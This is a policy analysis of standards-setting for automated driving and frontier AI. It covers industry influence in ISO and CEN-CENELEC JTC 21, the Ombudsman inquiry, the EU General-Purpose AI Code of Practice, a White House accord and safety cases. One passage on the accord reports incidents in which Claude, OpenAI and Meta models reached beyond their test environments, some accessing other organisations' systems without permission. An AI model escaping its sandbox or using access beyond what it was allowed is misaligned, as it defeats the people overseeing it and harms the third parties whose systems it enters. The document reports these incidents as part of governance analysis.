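Sixty safety specialists from eleven companies wrote the 157-page white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019). DEKRA's *An Automated Driving Standard* (2019) lists the companies as Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. They included carmakers, parts suppliers, chip makers and a mapping company. Audi's *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving* describes the white paper as a non-binding framework for developing, testing and validating automated passenger cars.

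The white paper starts from 12 guiding principles, which the specialists turned into capabilities the car must have, and then into design elements that provide them (HERE, 2019). For example, a principle that the car must stay safe when a part fails could lead to a requirement that it can always stop, and then to a second braking system. The paper covers level 3 and level 4 systems.

The companies wanted more than a white paper. In slides from December 2019, they called for global standardisation to complement regional safety initiatives. ISO published a Technical Report on the same subject a year later, and replaced it with a Technical Specification in 2025:

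| Document | Published | Pages | Who had to agree | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety First for Automated Driving* | July 2019 | 157 | Eleven companies | The companies invited others to join |
| ISO/TR 4804 | December 2020 | 111 | A simple majority of the participating countries that voted | ISO withdrew it in spring 2025 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | 158 | Two-thirds of the participating countries that voted | ISO marked it for revision in December 2025 |

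The Technical Specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), keeps the white paper's general approach. It also starts from safety principles, covers levels 3 and 4, and deals with safety by design, verification and validation. It adds what developers should do after cars go on sale. It replaces ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020) and drops cybersecurity from the title.

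These similarities do not prove ISO worked from the companies' text. HERE described the white paper as a summary of "widely known" methods, so other engineers could have arrived at a similar structure. ISO says its principles come from publications used worldwide. Comparing the three documents line by line would show how much of the wording ISO kept, but not who asked for each change.

If the white paper shaped ISO's documents, it gave established carmakers and their suppliers an early advantage over several specialist developers. VentureBeat reported that Cruise, Zoox, Tesla, Aurora, Pony.ai, Nvidia and Yandex had not taken part. A spokesperson for the group replied that the paper had been open to any company that asked.

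The ISO Technical Specification also exempts automated driving systems that were already in use or under development when it was published, according to the Swedish standards body's page on it. That spares companies from reworking existing systems. But such exemptions are common in standards, and there is no public record of who proposed this one.

### Who takes part in the automotive committees

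ISO does not publish who employs the experts in its working groups, so outsiders cannot calculate industry's share of the groups that wrote ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. UL Solutions counted 17 countries among the experts on ISO/PAS 8800 but gave no breakdown by employer.

Some companies advertise their involvement. In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA says it led the UK delegation and contributed to the core of the standard. The firm sells engineering and testing services to carmakers, so it has relevant experience and a commercial interest in what the standard requires.

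Industry associations also have a place in the national committees. The VDA, the German carmakers' association, hosts DIN's whole committee for automotive standards, and DIN lists the VDA's Berlin headquarters as the contact address for the German mirror group assigned to ISO/TS 5083. This makes it easy for German companies to agree on a position, but it does not mean that the VDA decides how the committee votes.

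The panel that wrote UL 4600 was organised differently. UL follows the rules of the American National Standards Institute, which usually considers a safety standards panel balanced if no single interest group holds more than a third of the seats. Carmakers could not outvote everyone else on such a panel. ISO has no equivalent limit, because countries hold the votes and each decides whom to consult.

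### Counting the members of JTC 21

The most detailed public count of JTC 21's members comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*. Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) is a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and Euronews (2025) reported its findings on 9 January of that year. CEO found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
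| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together accounted for 55% of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory identified as JTC21 members. It found most of them by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom others had described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles, but could not confirm everyone's membership.

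The sample was also incomplete, because the European Commission put the committee at more than 200 experts. If the committee had exactly 200, including all 143 in the sample, industry's share would be between 39% (if none of the other 57 worked for companies or consultancies) and 68% (if all of them did).

Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership. But a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn, which could inflate the industry share. Companies might equally tell their staff not to mention it, which could lower the share.

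The count gives limited support to CEO's more specific claim that the largest technology companies dominate. About 13 corporate members, nearly a quarter, worked for US companies, the same number as CEO found from civil society. Four of them worked at Microsoft and four at IBM. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence of industry dominance comes mainly from interviews. One anonymous expert heard people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting, then learned that they all had the same line manager. This is possible because a multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office, while a small company usually joins only one.

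Countries cast the votes, so the makeup of their national committees matters. CEO found that industry made up more than half of the French AI committee and civil society made up 4%. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part in European work, two of the 89 committee members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations, according to CEO. A delegation leader has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, but one JTC 21 expert told CEO that a leader can weaken it in the presentation, for instance by supporting a proposal without enthusiasm.

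### Two official answers about the industry share

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that most participants still came from industry. It had no official figures, but said civil society was better represented than in work on other product safety laws.

The European Commission later gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Citing a survey of JTC 21, the Commission wrote that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

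The survey does not settle the question. ETUC, the European trade union body that leads JTC 21's work on inclusiveness, reports that 146 of 195 eligible people replied and that they may not be representative. If 74 respondents were from outside industry, they would be just over half of those who replied. But if everyone who did not reply worked in industry, people from outside industry would be only 38% of the committee.

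Consultants may explain much of the disagreement. CEO grouped them with industry, while some self-employed consultants may have described themselves as independent in the survey. Without consultancies, CEO's figure for industry falls from 55% to 38%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them, so outsiders cannot tell which grouping is more accurate.

### Who pays

ISO, CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft their standards. The experts' employers usually cover their time and travel. A company that sells AI systems can treat this as a business cost, since it may later have to follow the standards, but a non-profit has to find the money elsewhere. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to JTC 21's documents.

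EU law gives some groups help with this. The Commission funds four organisations to represent particular interests in European standardisation:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These sums cover all the standards they work on, from machinery to AI. The four can join discussions but cannot vote. Their support is also weaker in the national committees, where countries form their positions. In the European Commission's *WORKSTREAM 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of 14 member states reported having no contact point to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part.

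The funding has given SBS and ETUC more than a minor role in JTC 21. SBS leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC and SBS prompted the committee to set up its task group on inclusiveness in January 2023. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) says this group would propose performance indicators to help the working groups monitor their practice. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists ANEC, ETUC, SBS and several non-profit bodies among those at the November 2025 plenary, which had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries.

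Consumer and worker groups have less access to ISO, which writes the automotive standards. A former representative of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the four funded organisations have no automatic right to join ISO and IEC committees. Even with that right, they would need about twice the resources to follow both European and international standards work.

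### What closed minutes hide

Outsiders can comment on a JTC 21 draft during its public enquiry and later buy the finished standard, but they cannot read the minutes or working documents. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants must also not reveal other attendees' identities or employers unless those attendees agree or the official minutes include the information.

So outsiders can't find out who proposed a clause, who objected or which company employed either of them. Nor can they tell whether an objection failed because the evidence was weak or because the objector had few allies. The same is true of the ISO groups that wrote the automotive documents. Members can see more, but the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. When CEO asked for the experts' employers, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

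The Commission cited personal data and copyright as reasons for keeping the lists and minutes closed. It added that anyone interested could register with a national standards body and ask to take part. This is practical for a specialist with time, but not for a journalist or citizen who wants to check one decision.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

CEO complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws.

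The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She put questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). The central issue was how far the Commission is responsible for what private standards bodies do. The EU's Court of Justice had held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

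The Commission accepted that duty but said that it may not interfere in the technical content. It described several checks that it does carry out:

- Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. Five of them come from the unit that supervises how the AI Act is put into practice.
- In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fit together.
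- Its own staff will assess the finished standards, using a checklist that asks, among other things, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
- After it lists a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can withdraw the listing.

It rejected the rules for expert groups because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, that requirement would exclude companies that sell AI systems. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but not against publishing who employs each expert, since a company can disclose its interest in a standard and still take part.

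In an April 2026 letter, the Ombudsman wrote that important questions about transparency remained and asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. The letter is reproduced in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The decision, dated 25 November, found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to increase civil society's role. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the result two days later under a headline about the call for transparency, which could suggest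 that CEO had won.

The suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's authority. The finding of no maladministration concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether companies have too much influence.

### Tracing influence in the texts

The best-documented attempt to influence a JTC 21 standard concerned quality management. According to CEO, a Microsoft employee edited the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. An expert who sat on both committees told CEO that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001.

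JTC 21 agreed instead to go through it line by line and keep only what suited the AI Act, which produced EN 18286. If the expert's account is right, the companies lost on the main question, although EN 18286 may still contain passages they preferred. CEN and CENELEC have since considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, but complying with it would not give a presumption of conformity under the Act.

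CEO says the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level. They offered no direct evidence, and a disagreement about whether to reuse an existing standard could cause a long delay without anyone intending it.

Companies can also influence a text by writing the first version. CEO found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. It could identify the editors of seven ISO and IEC standards, and six of the seven worked for companies. Editors propose answers to comments, but the other experts can challenge those answers.

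National votes are a further check. The working group's unanimous draft of EN 18286 failed its public enquiry, according to ETUC. Too few countries voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. Reviewers sent 1,288 comments, and the group scheduled five days in London in March 2026 to deal with the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version in July.

Unanimous agreement among the experts present was therefore a poor predictor of whether countries would accept the draft. But ETUC did not say which countries voted against it or why, so the vote may have favoured companies that found the draft too strict or critics who found it too weak.

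One idea in the automotive standards can be linked to a researcher instead of a carmaker. Simon Burton, who led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, wrote the 2022 paper *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model. As with the white paper, the only evidence for the link is the resemblance and Burton's involvement, because the minutes that might confirm it are not public.

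### Technical expertise and value judgements

The Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Companies also have much of the test data. A carmaker knows, for example, how often its cameras fail in fog. A committee that doesn't know this could easily write a requirement that nobody can meet or a test that misses the danger.

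Critics reply that standards also decide questions that cannot be settled with data. Suppose that software for ranking job applicants recommends 40 of every 100 qualified men for interview and 34 of every 100 equally qualified women. Engineers can measure this gap and estimate the cost of closing it, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told CEO that decisions about fundamental rights should not be left to private organisations.

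The eleven companies made a similar judgement for automotive safety when they aimed for cars that are "safer than the average driver". Governments later chose the competent and careful human driver as the benchmark in UN Regulation 185. If careful drivers had half as many crashes as average ones, a system with 20% fewer crashes than average would meet the companies' aim but fail the governments' test.

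Adding more civil society members may not be enough to solve this problem. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that wider participation would bring in more points of view but was unlikely to provide the political and legal guidance needed to interpret the Act's requirements. It also proposed changes to the institutions.

Committees can also leave value judgements out of a standard, as ISO/PAS 8800 does by letting the developer set error limits. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told CEO that many participants preferred standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. Reducing industry's influence in the committee would change little if the finished standard still left these judgements to each company. Governments can set limits themselves, as they did for some manoeuvres in UN Regulation 157, but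 only where they know enough to choose a number.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling documents. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for ISO/TS 5083, and DIN's price starts at €259.90. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper by companies in the industry, is openly available, so the public can read what industry proposed more easily than what ISO adopted.

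The Court of Justice limited this practice for EU law on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because these standards form part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal lists it, so drafts, expert contributions and minutes remain protected. On that reading, the ruling applied to EN 18286 only from October 2026, when its listing took effect, and people who wanted to influence earlier versions had no right to see them outside the public enquiry. The Ombudsman noted in April that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to minutes and lists of participants.

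ISO's automotive standards are not harmonised standards, so the ruling does not directly cover them. UN Regulation 157 refers to ISO 26262, but members of the public still have to buy the standard to read it.

### Changing the law on standards

The EU's current law on standardisation, Regulation 1025/2012, dates from a time when harmonised standards dealt mainly with the safety of physical products. It requires standards bodies to encourage a range of interest groups to take part and to report to the Commission each year. The request for AI standards adds a report every six months describing how CEN and CENELEC have involved small firms and societal groups. Neither the regulation nor the request requires them to publish who employs their experts.

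The Commission could preside over the drafting instead of sending officials to observe. This would make it clearer who was responsible for value judgements, and citizens could hold the Commission to account through Parliament and the courts. But the Commission would then assess standards whose drafting it had led, and it would still need industry's data. It would also have to give up its position that the technical content is a matter for the standards bodies.

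A less drastic option would be to keep the committees as they are but require them to publish each expert's employer and, for consultants, the client. That would provide the information CEO tried to find through LinkedIn. Some companies might send fewer people, and CEN and CENELEC would have to change their confidentiality rules.

Lawmakers have an opportunity to consider such changes because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one. Consultants working for the Commission had surveyed companies about the current system in spring 2026 (Intellera Consulting and Fraunhofer ISI, *Review of the EU Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). In October, OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. EU laws of this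 kind usually take more than a year to pass, so JTC 21 will probably write most of the AI Act's standards under the existing rules.

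## What rules apply to frontier models while no harmonised standard exists?

JTC 21 is writing its standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. By 21 October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. A company that releases a frontier model in the EU must still meet the AI Act's duties, and it can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it does. The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord with six companies.

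### The missing request

Under Article 40 of the Act, the Commission's requests for standards should also cover the duties for general-purpose models "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first and learn from how companies applied it. Companies might therefore have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

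That date still looks realistic. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took almost 41 months from the Commission's first request to its listing. At the same pace, a request in December 2026 would produce a listed standard in about May 2030.

The Commission's proposed reform of EU standardisation would not change this much. It aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). But it would also let companies, under certain conditions, use interim results and outside technical specifications to support conformity, which could help with frontier models sooner than a finished standard would.

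There is a reasonable case for waiting, because harmonised standards are supposed to reflect established good practice and companies have tested models for dangerous abilities for only a few years. A standard based on today's tests could be obsolete before the Commission listed it. But the longer the Commission waits, the longer companies must rely on a code of practice, which lawmakers intended as a stopgap. Article 55 of the Act lets providers rely on such codes only until a harmonised standard is published.

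### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups, and other interested parties commented on their drafts. The experts responsible for the safety chapter said in a statement that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The Code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July (Jackson, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, 2025).

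The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed found no Chinese signatories in 2025, and the Commission's list has none.

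Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it has to find another way to show that it meets them.

### What the safety chapter asks for

Suppose a provider thinks its next model might help attackers break into computer networks. Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), it would work through these steps:

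1. **Framework.** The provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and limits systemic risks. The framework includes estimates of when its models might exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far.
2. **Risk assessment.** The provider must consider four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others. For cyberattacks, it might test whether the model can find and exploit flaws in a copy of a real network. Independent outside evaluators normally take part.
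3. **Acceptance criteria.** The provider defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it leaves a safety margin in case its tests understate the danger.
4. **Mitigations.** The provider adds safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse, and protects the model's weights from theft. If the risk is still unacceptable, it may not go ahead with the release.
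5. **Reporting.** The provider sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable. The public may see only a summary.
6. **Incidents.** After release, the provider reports serious incidents. It has two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

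Each provider sets its own tiers. One company might start its top tier for cyberattacks at models that break into the test network in 20% of attempts, and another at 50%. Both could satisfy the Code if they justified their choice, even though a model that succeeded in 30% of attempts would need the strictest safeguards only at the first company.

### Why signing gives no presumption of conformity

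*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

Following a code of practice gives a provider weaker protection than following a harmonised standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code as evidence of compliance, while Article 40 reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal. The Commission could therefore challenge a signatory's tests for cyberattacks without having to rebut a presumption that the signatory complies.

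Following the Code gives a company no presumption of conformity, but this may matter less in practice than it seems, because the Commission both endorsed the Code and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It would matter more if a dispute reached court, or if the Commission came to think the Code was out of date.

### One duty in detail

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It is a short part of the safety chapter, but its meaning was unclear enough that the Commission published a separate report on it on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code.

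The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it sees the greatest need for clarification. This measure requires providers to assign four responsibilities and describe them in their framework. The Code suggests who might hold each one:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A risk committee of the board |
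| Ownership | Managing the risks from particular models | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Testing whether the whole arrangement works | The head of internal audit |

Suppose the head of research wants to release the model next week, but the tests for cyberattacks have covered only small networks. The chief risk officer can object, and has less reason to stay quiet because they aren't responsible for releasing products. Internal audit later checks whether the company followed its own rules, and the board committee hears from all three.

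Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk officer who cannot run the model at scale has to rely on the research team's results. Measure 8.3 concerns risk culture, meaning whether staff take a balanced approach to risk.

The report first interprets the measures as law, from their wording, context and purpose. It then notes how they reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the legal interpretation and the industry practice to recommend what providers should do first. For Measure 8.1 it adds a detailed checklist. The four responsibilities closely resemble the "three lines" model from banking, in which business managers own a risk, a separate risk department challenges them and internal auditors check both.

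*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out a similar structure in its criteria for rating companies' safety policies. The criteria include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk. An outsider can check from documents whether these roles and bodies exist, but would find it much harder to tell whether the risk officer could stop a release.

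### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act also lets it fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to every provider covered by the rules, whether or not it has signed the Code.

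LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes a draft Commission regulation on how models would be evaluated. The Commission could obtain access to a model's programming interface, source code and weights, and to the infrastructure it runs on. It could also appoint outside experts, subject to rules on their independence. With access to the weights, evaluators could try to remove a model's safeguards and test how it behaves without them, which they cannot do through an ordinary user account.

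Some jurisdictions outside the EU also have binding rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* identifies laws of some depth in South Korea, Kenya and Japan, which place most duties on the provider.

### The White House accord

In the US, an executive order of 2 June 2026 encouraged developers of advanced models to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had specified 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The voluntary framework for these pre-release reviews was not public in September, when advocacy groups asked President Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to release it.

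On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the accord.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

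- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

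The clause on entering computer systems followed real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The layers correspond roughly to the four responsibilities in Commitment 8. The accord, a voluntary American text, is stricter on outside assurance because it always calls for an outside auditor, whereas Measure 8.1 requires internal assurance and adds outside assurance only where appropriate.

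The accord's legal effect is much weaker because it creates no regulatory requirements, although it leaves open future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord originally had no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December:

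| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls, and try to have an independent board committee check compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, so an auditor might confirm that a company followed its own rules without assessing whether they were strict enough.

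It is also not settled who is qualified to do this work. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, raised the problem of who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the problem is real, and the EU has it too. The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence to expect of outside evaluators, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

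### Formal standards work

Formal standards bodies have so far covered only parts of the subject. ETSI, the third recognised European standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC, published a specification on basic cybersecurity for AI models and systems in April 2025. By January 2026 it had made this a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard can help a provider protect its model from attack, but it does not cover whether the model is too dangerous to release. The Commission has not listed it under the AI Act.

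The US standards institute, NIST, published a risk management profile for generative AI in July 2024. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. That draft overlaps most with the Code's safety chapter, but it is voluntary and does not cover models that escape human control.

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, has also been working on ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems. One planned part covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This work could eventually supply methods for the evaluations that the Code requires.

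The G7 countries have also agreed on a common format for voluntary disclosure, which at least 20 developers have used to publish accounts of how they manage risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Binding international rules are less likely to win American support. The US delegation rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

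### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Who wrote it | Legal effect | Time to write | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (EN 18286) | JTC 21, with votes by national bodies | Presumption of conformity | Almost 41 months from first request to listing | New draft, public enquiry and listing |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Accepted way to show compliance, without the presumption | About nine months | The AI Office can arrange a revision |
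| White House accord | The White House and the companies | None | Not known | The signatories can agree changes whenever they meet |
| NIST's misuse guidance | NIST, with public comments | None | Still a draft in January 2025 | NIST can issue a new version |

The experts finished the Code in less than a quarter of the time that EN 18286 took, partly because no country had a vote on the text. A small group of appointed experts decided matters such as how far to trust companies to set their own risk tiers, which JTC 21 would have had to negotiate among more than 200 people.

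The accord is even easier to change, as the White House showed when it added deadlines nine weeks after the signing. Companies can leave it just as easily because it is only a promise, whereas a company that left the Code would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

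## Which automotive lessons carry over to frontier AI standards?

Six lessons from the automotive record could apply to frontier AI: publish an interim document early, split off the hardest subject, ask for a safety case where no accepted test exists, avoid legal deadlines that depend on unwritten standards, divide duties between a model's maker and the firm that builds it into a product, and find independent experts before drafting starts. The lesson about deadlines carries over almost unchanged because it concerns how committees work. The others need more adjustment, mainly because a frontier model is not designed for a fixed set of conditions.

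Two international expert reports treated safety engineering as useful for general-purpose AI but hard to transfer. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that best practices from fields such as aircraft and nuclear power are difficult to translate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called safety and reliability engineering particularly relevant and listed techniques that could help developers assess risk.

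### Why a frontier model is harder to assess than a car

Engineers judge an automated car's safety only within its operational design domain, but general-purpose models have no equivalent. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without one, their risk is intractable to evaluate because they have so many possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every purpose.

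The ratings in ISO 26262 also depend on engineers being able to estimate how often a car will be in a dangerous situation. Those situations usually arise by chance, as when a pedestrian crosses while the sun is low, but people who want to misuse a model look for requests that get past its safeguards. If one request in a million does so, the average failure rate is a poor guide to the harm, because a developer testing random requests might never find one that works, while an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly and share it.

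The harms to be covered are also less settled for frontier AI than for cars. ISO 26262 grades physical injuries. For frontier models, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, while Clymer and colleagues (2024) set a lower threshold of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, ask whether a model that pursues a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches such a threshold. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), work on safety cases for general-purpose models has dealt almost exclusively with large-scale risks.

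Extreme harms are also hard to fit into the usual risk calculation, which combines probability and severity. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, even if a model had only a negligible chance of causing one. They suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop once further measures would cost grossly more than they gain. But no finite cost is excessive compared with an infinite harm, so the principle alone does not solve the problem, and someone still has to decide what probability is small enough.

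Finally, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A retrained pedestrian detector may be better or worse at detecting pedestrians, but its task is the same. A new language model may be able to write attack code that its predecessor could not, and the safety evidence for the predecessor may not address that danger at all.

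### Giving the model a narrower job

Khlaaf proposes extending the operational design domain to general-purpose AI. An assessor would describe each use by its application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. The assessor would then look for hazards that arise from combinations of these factors. In one of Khlaaf's examples, someone uses a skin-cancer classifier on a patient whose skin tone is poorly represented in the training data.

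The size of this task depends on who does it. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, eight main roles for people and 19 protected characteristics, which already give 2,584 combinations. A hospital that wants to summarise patient notes can fix the application and reduce the number to 152, but a company that sells access to its model for almost any purpose can't narrow the list this way.

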